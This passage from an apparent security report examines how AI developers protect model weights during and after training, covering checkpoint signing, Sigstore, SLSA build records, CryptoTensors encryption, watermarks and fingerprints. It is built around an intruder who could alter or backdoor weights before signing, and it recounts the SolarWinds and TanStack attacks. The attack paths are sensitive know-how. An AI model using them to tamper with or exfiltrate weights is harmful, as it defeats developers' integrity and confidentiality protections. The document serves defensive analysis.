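| Node memory, before the write to disk | Days 1 to 60 | The checkpoint that the job writes from it |
| Sixty stored checkpoints | From each save until deletion | Any run or release that starts from that checkpoint |
| Evaluation copies | During tests, and often afterwards | The test results |
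| Converted copies, such as quantized ones | From conversion until deletion | Whoever uses that version |
| Backups | Often long after someone deletes the original | Anything the company restores from them |
| File caches | Until the system reuses or clears the memory | Jobs that read the file from the cache |
| The encrypted, signed file | From day 61 | Nothing, if users check the signature |

The company should also record, on each line of the inventory, who can read the copy and when its protection starts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends limiting how many people can access the weights without anyone else's agreement. To make that practical, it recommends that engineers do their normal work through controlled interfaces. The inventory shows how far the company is from that goal, because every copy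 that an evaluation team can download adds the whole team to the number of people with such access.

Which copies on the list matter depends on whether the company is protecting confidentiality or integrity. An attacker who can read one copy of the final weights can break confidentiality, however well the company protects the others. The integrity of the release depends on the copies it was derived from. Changing an evaluation copy doesn't alter the released model, although it could make a bad model pass its tests.

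### Protecting each checkpoint as it is written

If day 61 is too late, the company could encrypt and sign every checkpoint when the job saves it. Google (2025) similarly recommends that developers sign a model during training and that users verify it before every use, including before starting another training run from it.

This would remove a weakness in the running example. The intruder could write to checkpoint storage, so without interfering with training, they could have replaced the day-60 checkpoint after training ended and before the company prepared the final file from it. A signature from day 60 would expose the swap, as long as the intruder couldn't use the key. The checkpoints from the first 39 days would also have signatures from before the intrusion, which will matter if the company wants to return to one of them.

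Encrypting each checkpoint removes most of the exposure to an attacker who can reach only the storage. Each checkpoint is then readable only until the job finishes encrypting it, rather than for up to 60 days. If the job encrypts in memory, no readable version reaches the disk.

The keys are harder to keep away from someone on the nodes. A job can encrypt checkpoints with a public key and leave the private key elsewhere, but it needs a decrypted checkpoint each time it restarts. Large runs restart often. Maurya and colleagues cite a failure every 2.8 hours during the 54-day training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Evaluation jobs also need decrypted checkpoints, which on a platform like ByteDance's could happen more than a hundred times a day. An intruder with root on a node that loads a decrypted checkpoint can read the weights, or the key itself if the node receives it. Giving each checkpoint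 its own key helps, because a restart then exposes only the checkpoint it loads.

None of these measures protects the weights while the GPUs are using them. Google says signing lets every user trust the model, provided the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". Encrypting and signing each checkpoint gives the company sixty values of t instead of one, but the intruder is present before every one from day 40 onwards. If the intruder changes the weights in memory on day 50, the job will encrypt the altered checkpoint that evening and the company will sign it.

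## Testing signatures and build records against that attacker

The company in the running example ends up with a valid signature on a model that the intruder may have altered. Whether the signature has failed depends on what it is meant to prove.

### Signing the model on day 61

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. Engineers from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA helped write the format. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue this way since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

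The format puts one signature on the whole model. If the company signed the weights and the tokenizer separately, someone could pair the new weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would still pass. On day 61, the process would go like this:

1. The signing program computes a SHA-256 hash of each file, including the configuration and the tokenizer. It can hash several files in parallel, and it can hash very large files in pieces.
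2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, written in a fixed form so that the same model always produces the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, using either a private key that the company keeps or a short-lived certificate from a service called Sigstore.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, leaving the model files as they were. If the company uses Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log.
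5. A user's program later checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hashes from the files on the user's disk, and compares them with the list. If one hash differs, the check fails.

A user who needs only some of the files can check only those, which helps when a model hub offers the same model in several formats. The signature doesn't cover files that the manifest doesn't list, so CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject models that contain any.

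### Signing without a long-lived key

A company that signs with an ordinary private key has to guard it for years, because anyone who copies the key can sign as the company. Sigstore replaces that key with one the signer uses for a few minutes.

The signer (a person or a program, such as a training job) first logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a token that proves its identity. The signer then creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the signer's identity. The certificate goes into one public log, and the signature goes into another with a timestamp. The timestamp shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid, so users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

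The user also has to tell the checking program which identity and identity provider to expect. Anyone with an account can get a certificate in their own name, so a valid Sigstore signature on a model is almost meaningless unless the program checks who signed it.

Using Sigstore removes the company's long-lived signing key from the trusted computing base, but adds the identity provider, the company's account there, and Sigstore's certificate authority, which all belong in the threat model. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, someone who takes over the authority can issue a certificate for any identity, and someone who takes over an identity provider can sign as any of its users. For a small company, the change is probably still an improvement, since Google and GitHub are better at guarding accounts than most companies are at guarding keys.

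### What a valid result proves

According to Sigstore, a valid signature shows that the signer authenticated with the stated identity at the stated time. It doesn't show that the signer had the right to use that account, that they should have signed those files, or that the files are good.

In the running example, this means that someone who could use the company's signing identity signed a manifest on day 61, and that the user's files match it. The result doesn't show what happened in the 60 days before.

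CoSAI makes a stronger claim, that a user who checks the signature can be assured the model is the one its producer intended to release. That follows only if the producer signed what it intended to sign. It also requires that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, a condition Google attached to its own guarantee in April 2025. In the running example, the attacker compromises that infrastructure on day 40.

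CoSAI also argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the infrastructure that makes the model and the separate infrastructure that signs it. This is true of an attacker who wants to forge a signature, but an attacker on the training machines can change the model and wait for the company to sign it.

### Altered before signing, or signed by the attacker

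A bad model can get a valid signature in two ways. Someone may alter the model before the company unknowingly signs it, or an attacker may use the company's signing identity to sign a model of their own. Most improvements to signing address the second case.

Short-lived credentials limit how long that attacker can do harm. A stolen private key works until the company notices and replaces it, perhaps years later, whereas a stolen Sigstore certificate is soon useless because it lasts only long enough to sign one model. But an attacker who still controls the account or the job can request another certificate, and the request will pass the authority's identity check.

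Keeping the signing key in a hardware device has a similar effect. The device signs on request but never releases the key, so the attacker can't use the key elsewhere. They can still submit a bad model for signing from any machine whose requests the device accepts.

Public logs help the company detect signatures it didn't make. If it releases four models a year and the log shows a fifth signature in its name, something is wrong. Attackers can't easily keep their signatures out of the log, because a user's program should reject any signature that isn't there. But Sigstore warns that detection relies on monitoring, so a company that never checks the log gets little from it. Monitoring also becomes harder as the company signs more. If a run signs nearly 50 checkpoints a day, the rate at which the Apertus run saved them, one extra signature could go unnoticed unless a program matches every log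 entry to a checkpoint the job saved.

None of these measures helps if the company signs, in good faith, a model that the intruder altered on day 50. The certificate is fresh, the key never leaves its device, and the log contains one new signature on the expected day.

### Signing as early as possible

CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible. Because an insider could tamper with the model between the end of training and its publication, CoSAI recommends signing at both points. In the running example, that means adding the day-60 signature, which would expose an overnight swap.

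When the company signs early, the method matters as much as the timing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes a design in which the training workflow obtains the certificate itself. If training frameworks build this in, an engineer who saves a model with an ordinary command will also sign it. Developers are much more likely to use this than a separate signing procedure, but it can put the signing identity on the training machines.

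In the running example, the intruder has root on six of those machines. Letting the job sign would close the one-night gap, but the intruder could then probably take the job's token from memory and sign any model as the company's training system, which they can't do now.

It is better for the job to send the hashes to a separate service, which signs them with a key that the job can't reach. The intruder could still send the hashes of an altered model. But if the service checks which job sent each request and when, the intruder could not sign at any time they liked or make up the rest of the statement. The service needs some information about how the model was produced, which it can also record for users.

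### Build records

A provenance record describes how, where and from which inputs someone made an artefact. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) list what such a record could contain for a training run, including the versions of the datasets and scripts, the libraries, the optimizer settings, the random seeds, and the hashes of the logs and the finished model. They also propose an automatic gate that admits, quarantines or blocks a model depending on the evidence that comes with it. Their position paper plans experiments but doesn't report any. They acknowledge that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors and that signed records won't always be available or reliable.

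The best-known standard for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). In version 1.2, a tenant runs a build on a shared platform and chooses the code and settings. The platform's control plane sets up a clean environment, starts the job and, from level 2 upwards, writes the record. On a training cluster, the tenant would be the research team.

A user who receives the model and its record first checks the signature and confirms that the hash in the record matches the file. The user then looks up the platform in their own list of trusted platforms, which gives the highest level they accept for each. Finally, they compare the code repository and settings in the record with the expected ones. An ordinary model signature doesn't support these checks on the code and settings. If an attacker trains a different model from their own copy of the code, the user can reject it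 even though it came from the right cluster.

SLSA has three build levels above zero.

**Level 1** requires a build record to exist. The record may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA describes it as "trivial to bypass or forge". It is useful for catching mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code. In the running example, the intruder could edit the record.

**Level 2** requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the record. The user's check will then fail if anyone changes the record or the file. If the control plane signs on day 60, the company can also detect a swap in storage before it prepares the release on day 61. But the intruder can still alter the model while it trains, and the platform will sign a record containing the altered model's hash. Level 2 requires some protection against tenants who tamper with the record, but sets no minimum strength for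 it. If the cluster leaves its signing credentials on the training nodes, an intruder with root could take them and sign false records.

**Level 3** requires the platform to keep signing secrets away from the steps the tenant controls. The platform must also isolate builds from one another, even within the same project, so that one job can't change another's memory, leave something behind for the next job, or plant false entries in a shared cache.

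These requirements would have made the intrusion harder. An attacker who got code into another team's job, for example through a malicious dataset, should not have been able to reach this training run. The requirements would also have kept the signing key away from the six nodes, but they don't help much once the intruder has root there.

Part of the reason is that the specification makes an exception for the hash of the output. At level 3, the control plane must generate or check every other field in the record, but the hash may come from the job itself. The control plane doesn't have to confirm that the job produced that file. SLSA argues that this is harmless because any build can produce any file by copying it from input to output. If a job running an attacker's own code claims to have produced the company's real model, a user will reject the record anyway because it names the attacker's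 repository.

That argument applies to an attacker who has to start their own job, but the intruder in the running example is inside the company's real job, whose record lists the correct repository and settings. If the intruder makes that job report the hash of an altered model, the record will pass every check. Closing the exception wouldn't change this, because a control plane that computed the hash itself would hash the same altered file.

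The other reason is that SLSA says level 3 "does not cover compromise of the build platform itself". By "platform", SLSA means roughly the build's trusted computing base, including people. An intruder who controls the operating systems of six training nodes has compromised part of it. Even if the nodes count as part of the tenant's side because they only run the job, SLSA limits level 3 to making sure that a "well-intentioned build runs securely", and a job under the intruder's control is no longer well-intentioned.

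So the company could have a level 3 record in which every statement was true, with no trace of the intruder. It would list the right code, datasets, settings and cluster, and the correct hash of the altered model.

### Training runs and level 3

Engineers sometimes sideload code or data into a large training run, as Chaudhuri and colleagues described, and this practice fits level 3 badly. Level 3 allows outside influence on a build through the platform's own services only if the record lists it. The specification gives the example of a project owner who logs in to a running build and changes it. The record would include the login, and the user's check would fail because nobody expected a login. A training team would have to record every such intervention, and its users would need some way to tell acceptable ones from suspicious ones. An intruder who logs in through a route the platform doesn't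 track would leave no entry in the record.

Checkpoints are the other problem. When a run restarts after a failure, a checkpoint works much like a build cache, because one job writes a file and a later job trusts it. To reduce this risk in caches, SLSA recommends that either only the control plane can write an entry or each entry has its own level 3 record. In the running example, neither condition holds because the training job's account can overwrite any checkpoint. To claim level 3 for the whole run, the company should give each checkpoint a record and check that record before every restart.

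The table compares a day-61 signature with level 3 records for the attackers the company might face. It assumes that the attacker alters the model before day 61 and that someone checks the records.

| What the attacker can do | Does the signature expose the change? | Do level 3 records expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the day-60 checkpoint after training ends | No | Yes, its hash no longer matches the record |
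| Swap a checkpoint before the run restarts from it | No | Only if the job checks that checkpoint's own record |
| Merge malicious training code | No | Not directly, but the record names the version that contains it |
| Tamper with a library that the job uses | No | Perhaps, if the record lists the library |
| Control a training node with root access | No | No |
| Control the platform's control plane | No | No, and the attacker can sign false records |

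The row on libraries is marked "perhaps" because SLSA requires platforms to make only a best effort to list dependencies. A model's SLSA level also doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs, so a company could train at level 3 from a base model that has no build record.

Records are most useful when the attacker had to leave something in an input that the company kept. For example, investigators can use the record to find the exact code that ran if an engineer merged a malicious loss function, but they have no such input to read if an intruder changed the weights in a node's memory.

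### SolarWinds: an honest signature on malicious code

In the SolarWinds attack, someone reached the machines that make a product. CoSAI cites it as a case of leaked signing keys that allowed attackers to sign malicious software. SLSA instead says the attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* supports SLSA's version. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, examined the implant itself. The implant ran on a build server and checked every second for Microsoft's build tool. When the tool was running, the implant read its memory to see whether SolarWinds was building Orion, its network management product. If so, the implant replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor. The build then finished normally, and the implant restored the original file.

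The attackers took care to avoid detection. The implant checked the source file against a stored hash before replacing it, because replacing an unexpected version might have broken the build and led engineers to investigate. The backdoor code also suppressed compiler warnings. An engineer who looked at the source folder before or after the build would have seen clean code.

The infected updates carried a valid SolarWinds signature. CrowdStrike's analysis doesn't discuss signing, so we can't rule out from it that the attackers also had a key. But they didn't need one, because they changed the source code before it was compiled and the company's usual release process could then sign the infected product. CoSAI's advice to use short-lived certificates is sensible, but SolarWinds is a poor example of the need for them.

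The timeline also resembles the running example. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds said the attackers first got into its development environment on 4 September 2019 and began testing ways to inject code soon afterwards. The implant CrowdStrike examined has a build date of 20 February 2020, so the attackers apparently had more than five months to learn how the company built Orion before they made this version of the implant.

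Level 3 might have made the attackers' work harder. Their implant restarted whenever the server rebooted, but level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build, so to persist they would have had to compromise the part of the platform that creates those environments. A fresh environment on day 1 protects a 60-day training run much less, because an intruder who arrives on day 40 only has to last until day 60. Moving the run to clean machines at each restart would help more, as long as the checkpoint is also clean.

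### TanStack: valid build records on malicious packages

TanStack is a set of popular tools for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 of its packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The files had genuine build records, signed through Sigstore. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the malware, explains how the attackers got those records.

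The attackers began by proposing a change to TanStack's code from a copy of the repository. One of the project's automatic jobs ran code from such proposals before anyone approved them, and ran it with the repository's privileges. This let the attackers' code put altered files in a cache. TanStack's real release job later loaded the cache and ran the attackers' code, which searched the machine's memory, found the job's identity token and used it to publish the packages.

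The records correctly listed TanStack's repository, its release job and its main branch. A user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of Mistral, a French AI company.

TanStack had no long-lived signing key to steal, as Sigstore intends. The attackers instead stole a short-lived token and used it immediately. The same could happen to the company in the running example if it let its training job sign checkpoints.

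Kurmi (2026), of the security firm that detected the attack, reported that the packages carried valid level 3 records. The SLSA project disagrees, saying that npm's built-in records reach only level 2 because the platform didn't isolate one job's cache from another's or keep the signing identity away from the job. The project has an interest in showing that its highest level didn't fail, but its specification does require both protections at level 3, so the correction looks right.

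It may not have helped users much, though. The level comes from the user's own list of trusted platforms, so anyone who had wrongly listed this platform as level 3 would have accepted the packages as level 3. SLSA also acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce a record that passes. Level 3 would have blocked the route through the cache, but it would not have exposed malicious code that reached the release job in an approved way.

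SLSA suggests two checks that don't rely on the original platform's own records. Independent parties can rebuild a package on their own machines and compare the results, which is much more practical for small programs than for long training runs. The easier check is to look for unusual events around the release. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages failed because a test found a problem, but the packages had already been released. An alert for any release from a failed job could have caught this within minutes.

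With very little effort, a company that trains models could set up the same alert for a signature on a model whose training run had crashed or hadn't finished. The intruder in the running example wouldn't have set it off, because that run ended normally on day 60 and the company itself signed the model.

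## Testing encryption, watermarks and fingerprints against that attacker

Signatures and build records help users judge whether a model is genuine, but they don't stop an intruder from copying it. Companies use encryption to prevent that. Owners use watermarks and fingerprints later, to show that somebody else's model came from theirs.

### How CryptoTensors packages a model

CryptoTensors, the encrypted version of the SafeTensors format, is a useful test case because its designers describe the whole procedure and measured what it costs. A model file holds the weights in blocks of numbers called tensors, usually a few hundred of them. On day 61, packaging and later use would go like this:

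1. The packaging program makes a fresh random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with it. The encryption also produces a short tag, which later reveals any change to the encrypted data.
2. It encrypts, or "wraps", all of those tensor keys with a single master key.
3. It puts the wrapped keys, the tags and an access policy in the file's header. The header itself stays readable, so ordinary tools can still find each tensor.
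4. It signs the header with the company's private signing key.
5. A user's program checks the signature and the part of the policy that concerns the user's machine. If the master key is in a remote key service, the program then asks for it. The service checks the signature and its own part of the policy before releasing the key.
6. The program unwraps the tensor keys and decrypts each tensor when it first needs it.

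The signature covers only the header, but the header contains the tags, so nobody can change an encrypted tensor unnoticed. Zhu and colleagues let companies save time by encrypting only the most sensitive tensors. The others get no tag, so the signature can't be used to detect changes to their contents. The loading program also treats a file without the encryption fields as an ordinary SafeTensors file. Someone who can replace the file on a user's machine could therefore substitute an altered, unencrypted model, which the program would load unless another check requires the encrypted format.

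Zhu and colleagues tested the format on six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Saving an encrypted model took about 62% longer on average. For the largest model, writing the file to disk took 150 seconds instead of 77. In one tensor they examined closely, copying data in memory accounted for 78% of the extra time and encryption for 22%. At the largest model's rate, the 140-gigabyte file in the running example would take less than three extra minutes to save.

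Loading slows down more. The largest model took 108 seconds to load instead of 21 in one common program for running models, and 112 seconds instead of 8 in another. Once loaded, the models generated text nearly as fast as before. Speed is therefore a poor reason for a company to leave its final file unencrypted.

### Where to run the packaging program

The packaging program needs the master key, the signing key and the unencrypted weights, so it matters a lot which machine runs it. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy key service and exclude its protection and the distribution of keys from their threat model. They also leave a full account of how the format would work with a remote key service to future work. A company that adopts the format has to settle these matters itself.

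Packaging the model on a training node as soon as training ends is the simplest choice, but against an intruder with root on that node, it is worse than not packaging the model there. The intruder could already copy the weights, and packaging also exposes both keys, and with them every other release that the company wrapped with the same master key.

The company could instead keep both long-lived keys in a remote service. The node would send the tensor keys to the service for wrapping and the header for signing. This would require a change to CryptoTensors, because its packaging program is designed to hold the keys itself and its key service sends the master key to any user's program that satisfies the policy. With that change, the intruder couldn't steal either key, and the service could record every request. But the node would still hold the weights and create the tensor keys, so the intruder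 could read both. As with a hardware signing device, they could also submit an altered model for signing.

The safest of these arrangements is a separate clean machine that receives the day-60 checkpoint and packages it outside the cluster. Nothing on the training nodes can then read the keys, request operations that use them or interfere with the packaging. The machine must not share accounts with the cluster. It should also refuse file formats that can run code when loaded, because a malicious pickle file from a compromised node could give the intruder access to the machine and its keys. However, a clean machine will still encrypt and sign whatever weights it receives, including weights that the intruder altered on day 50.

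| Loss | Packaging on a training node | Packaging on a node, keys in a remote service | Packaging on a separate clean machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the weights before packaging | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Someone altered the weights during training | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| The intruder reads or alters the weights during packaging | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |
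| The intruder steals the master key or signing key | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The intruder uses the keys from a training node | Not prevented | Limited, if the service checks and logs requests | Prevented |
| A different thief later finds only the encrypted file | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

None of the arrangements helps with a copy that the intruder took earlier, because CryptoTensors controls access only to the new encrypted file. The access policy is in that file's header, and a user's program needs the key service to decrypt the file. The intruder's day-60 checkpoint has no such header and needs no key. If the company learned of the theft on day 75 and told the key service to refuse every request, customers couldn't load their copies, but the thief's copy would still work.

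The encrypted file also becomes readable again whenever someone uses it. The loading program keeps the decrypted tensors in ordinary memory, where an attacker with root on that machine can read them. (Encrypted memory is a separate protection.)

Some researchers have tried to avoid this weakness by building a key into the model itself. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, trained image classifiers that shuffle some of their internal results in a secret order. On a ten-class test, the classifiers were about 95% accurate with the right key and about 10% accurate with a wrong one, no better than guessing.

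A checkpoint stolen halfway through such a training run should be much less useful without the key, an advantage that encryption on day 61 lacks. But the training job needs the key throughout, so an intruder with root could take the key too. The protection was also weaker than the 10% figure suggests, because an attacker with 1,000 images for further training could restore a stolen classifier to 69–95% accuracy, depending on which layer the key protected.

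### What a watermark can show

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise a copy of a model. Neither watermarks nor fingerprints stop anyone from copying or running the model. They can provide evidence only after a theft, and only if the owner finds a suspect model and can examine it, which may never happen if the thief uses the model privately.

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides 64 bits in a model by default, each in a fact that the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model represents "Paris" as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a direction in space. For each fact, the owner chooses two random directions at right angles to each other, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then makes a small edit to the weights that turns the representation of "Paris" towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the model still answers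 "France". To test a suspect model, the owner checks which of its two directions each of the 64 representations is closer to and compares the resulting bits with the registered ones.

Dai and colleagues tried five ways of removing the mark from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: ordinary further training, further training with adapters, distillation (training a model to imitate another), quantization, and averaging the weights with those of another model. On average, the owner misread fewer than 1% of the bits in every test with access to the weights, and about 4% in the worst test with access only to the model's scores for selected words. The simulated attackers targeted layers 5 to 10 by default, but Dai and colleagues report that the mark also survived attackers who knew how the method worked.

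Those are good results for a copy that has the mark. In the running example, the company would insert the mark after training, so none of the sixty checkpoints would have it. Suppose a thief releases a model built from the day-60 checkpoint. The company's test still produces 64 bits, because each representation has to be closer to one direction or the other. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected number of matches is 64 × ½ = 32, with a standard deviation of √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4. The company would usually find between 24 and 40 matches. A model trained from scratch would give similar results, so the company couldn't tell from a score of 32 whether the suspect's model was stolen.

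A full match would be very strong evidence, because the probability of matching all 64 bits by chance is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion. Even if the company accepted up to four wrong bits, the probability would be only about one in 27 trillion.

These figures depend on unmarked models behaving like fair coins, which they may not do. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of a false match by assuming that unmarked models score around zero on its test. The five unmarked models tested scored between −0.22 and 1.37, clearly below the marked ones, which scored between 3.75 and 6.09. But further training with adapters cut one marked model's score from 3.75 to 0.66, below the highest unmarked score, although the individual bits of that mark were still readable. Before relying on calculated odds, a company should run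 its test on several unmarked models, including its own old checkpoints.

If the training job put a different mark in each checkpoint as it saved it, investigators could work out which checkpoint had leaked. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a 128-bit mark that records when and where a copy originated, such as the data centre or server. Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark's error rate stayed below 3% after a short period of further training. Marking would help against a thief who can reach only the storage, but an intruder with root can take the weights from memory before the job marks them. The intruder could also steal the secret that defines the mark and use it to remove the mark.

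Another possibility is to insert a mark early and hope that it lasts. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes inserting four 32-bit marks into a model one after another, with a round of further training between each, and reports that the earlier marks remained readable. But the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and the further training made only small updates to the weights. A mark inserted on day 1 of the running example would have to survive weeks of original training, which changes the weights far more.

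A watermark is designed to survive changes to the model, so a readable watermark is almost no evidence that the model is unaltered. If the intruder plants a backdoor on day 50, the company will mark the altered model on day 61, and the mark will be readable. It might be just as readable if someone planted the backdoor on day 65, after the marking.

### Fingerprinting the copies without a mark

A fingerprint identifies a model from properties it already has, so the owner doesn't need to insert anything. But some papers, such as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), use the word for a mark that the owner implants, which has the same timing problem as a watermark. A product description that mentions a "fingerprint" could mean either kind, so it's worth checking which.

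Some methods take the fingerprint directly from the stored weights, without running the model. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of certain weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions. In its tests, fingerprints were very similar between related models and clearly different between unrelated ones. *FNF* (2026) runs the model and bases the fingerprint on which parts respond together to the same inputs. It reports that this identifies a stolen model even after the thief has rearranged the weights and changed their dimensions.

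Dai and colleagues compared several older fingerprints with their own watermark. They measured AUC, the chance that a test gives a related model a higher similarity score than an unrelated one. Perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Among the fingerprints that had access to the weights, HuRef, REEF and PDF scored close to 1, but a fourth scored only 0.53 on one of the models. Most fingerprints that worked without access to the weights did little better than guessing. Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to overstate the results of the three that did well.

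This gives the company in the running example an option that a watermark doesn't. After discovering the theft on day 75, it can compare a suspect model with the day-60 checkpoint or any other checkpoint it still has. In the same tests, a check took 14 seconds with REEF and 63 seconds with HuRef. A model the thief built from the day-50 checkpoint should also resemble the final model, since most of the training was over by then. This may not hold for a checkpoint from the first few days, but the company can find out by comparing its own early and late checkpoints.

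A fingerprint can show that two models have a common origin, but not which party trained the original. The intruder has the same weights as the company and can compute the same fingerprint from them.

### Rival claims and dated commitments

The thief may claim that the company stole the model from them. Normally, if a thief adds a watermark to a stolen model, that copy carries both the thief's mark and the owner's. The owner's version has only one mark, which suggests that it came first. In the running example, the intruder took an unmarked copy. If they add their own mark, each side has a model with only its own mark, and a judge could not decide between their claims from the marks alone.

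The intruder might be able to forge a watermark without changing the weights. In a scheme like SEAL, someone who has the model can look at its representations first and then choose directions that match them, which would produce a perfect 64-bit "watermark" that nobody inserted. The one-in-18-quintillion probability of a chance match applies only if the claimant chose the facts, directions and bits before seeing the model.

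The standard defense against forged marks is a dated commitment, a short value, often based on a hash, that fixes the contents of a claim without revealing them. The owner posts it publicly with a trusted timestamp, and in a dispute the earlier claim wins. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that this makes forged marks useless, because a forger needs the model and can get it only after the owner has posted the commitment.

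That reasoning fails in the running example. The intruder could read the weights from day 40, while the company would naturally post its commitment on day 61, along with the signature. If the intruder copied the day-50 checkpoint and posted a commitment to it the same day, their claim would be eleven days older than the company's, and the rule meant to protect the owner would favour the intruder.

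The company can avoid this by posting a commitment to every checkpoint when the job saves it, starting on day 1. The intruder can copy the first 39 checkpoints from storage, but they can't post a commitment dated before they arrived. In a dispute, the company could produce checkpoints going back more than a month further than anything the intruder can show. If the company already signs each checkpoint through Sigstore, the timestamps in the public log should serve the same purpose with almost no extra work.

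Commitments don't stop someone who prepares a false claim before the victim's model exists, as Liu and colleagues showed on image classifiers. In many ownership tests, a judge gives the suspect model images chosen by the accuser and counts how often it gives the wrong answers the accuser predicted. The images are supposed to produce those answers only in the accuser's model and copies of it. A dishonest accuser can instead make small changes to images so that they fool most models trained for the same task, post a commitment to them, wait for someone else to train a model, and accuse that person of theft.

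Liu and colleagues tried this against six ownership schemes. It succeeded against all six when the judge used a moderate threshold for calling a model stolen, and against five at the strictest threshold. They could also have "proved" that Amazon's face-analysis service was a copy of their own model, although they knew nothing about its design or training data. The accuser didn't need a good model either, since in one test a classifier with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86%. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods that rely on a model's answers to chosen inputs.

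These experiments didn't test methods that read the mark or fingerprint from a model's weights, so they aren't evidence that SEAL or the spectral fingerprint has this weakness. They do show that a method can be very good at recognising stolen models and still lead to accusations against innocent people. Most of Dai and colleagues' tests measure only how well a mark survives a thief's attempts to remove it. A company that wants to use one of these methods in court should also check how it performs when the accuser is lying.

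Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could train several independent models and reject any claim that would also count all of them as stolen. This is practical for a small image classifier, but for a 70-billion-parameter language model it could cost more than the model in dispute, so a judge would probably have to use existing public models instead. The judge could also choose the test images. That would remove the accuser's chance to cheat, but for watermarks the judge would have to be involved before every release. Model owners can defend themselves by training their models to resist altered images. In one test, this cut the false match from 94% to 33% but also reduced the model's accuracy from 86% to 83%.

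## Writing down the security assumptions

Each protection in the running example depended on a condition that it didn't enforce. Encryption helped only against people who didn't already have a copy of the model, and a valid signature was good evidence about the weights only if nobody had compromised the training machines. Such conditions are called security assumptions. A customer can't discover them by inspecting the model file, so the company has to write them down.

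### How Internet standards handle assumptions

Internet protocol designers have long written down their security assumptions. They publish their designs in numbered documents called RFCs, and every RFC must have a section on security. Many of these sections were weak, so *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) set out what belongs in one. An author must list which attacks the protocol resists, which it doesn't, and which are out of scope "(and why!)".

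Authors must also document what a login method relies on. Rescorla and Korver's example is the old Unix password system, which is only as secure as its passwords of at most eight characters are hard to guess or obtain. Their sample text explains how an attacker could obtain one. They also want authors to describe the risk that remains once the protection is in place. IPsec, for instance, encrypts Internet traffic but "is useless if key management has been compromised".

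They follow their own advice by stating their largest assumption, that the computers at both ends of a connection are uncompromised. They add that designers can still limit the damage when this assumption is false.

Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, proposed that designers make a narrower assumption, that only their own end is sound, and plan for the other end being compromised. The IETF, which develops these standards, lists the draft as expired, but one idea in it is useful for trained models. Many newer protocols have "forward security", which means that someone who breaks in today can't read what the protocol sent before some earlier time.

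Encrypting each checkpoint with a public key and keeping the private key off the cluster would similarly protect the 39 checkpoints saved before the intruder arrived, except any that the intruder's nodes later decrypted. The company could promise this protection without assuming that the cluster remained uncompromised for all 60 days.

ISO/IEC 15408, the standard for evaluating the security of IT products, also treats assumptions as a separate subject, giving them their own clause next to the one on threats. It also separates the security objectives for the product from those for its operating environment.

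### What a statement must contain

For a trained model, a usable statement has seven parts. Leaving one out causes a particular kind of mistake.

1. **The artefact and the property.** The statement should identify the file by its hash and say whether the protection keeps it secret, reveals changes to it, or shows who released it. Otherwise, readers may think that "the model" includes the sixty checkpoints, or that encryption shows nobody tampered with the weights.

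2. **The start of protection.** A claim without a date seems to cover the model's whole history. In the running example, that would wrongly include the three weeks when the intruder was on the cluster and the company had protected nothing.

3. **Every machine, program and person trusted until then.** People tend to guard and investigate what is on the list. If it leaves out the evaluation machines or the cloud operator's staff, an investigator may never look at them.

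4. **Where the keys are, and from where someone can use them.** Arkko and Farrell point out that an attacker can sometimes use a key without obtaining the secret itself. A statement that says only "the key is in a hardware device" leaves out which machines the device obeys.

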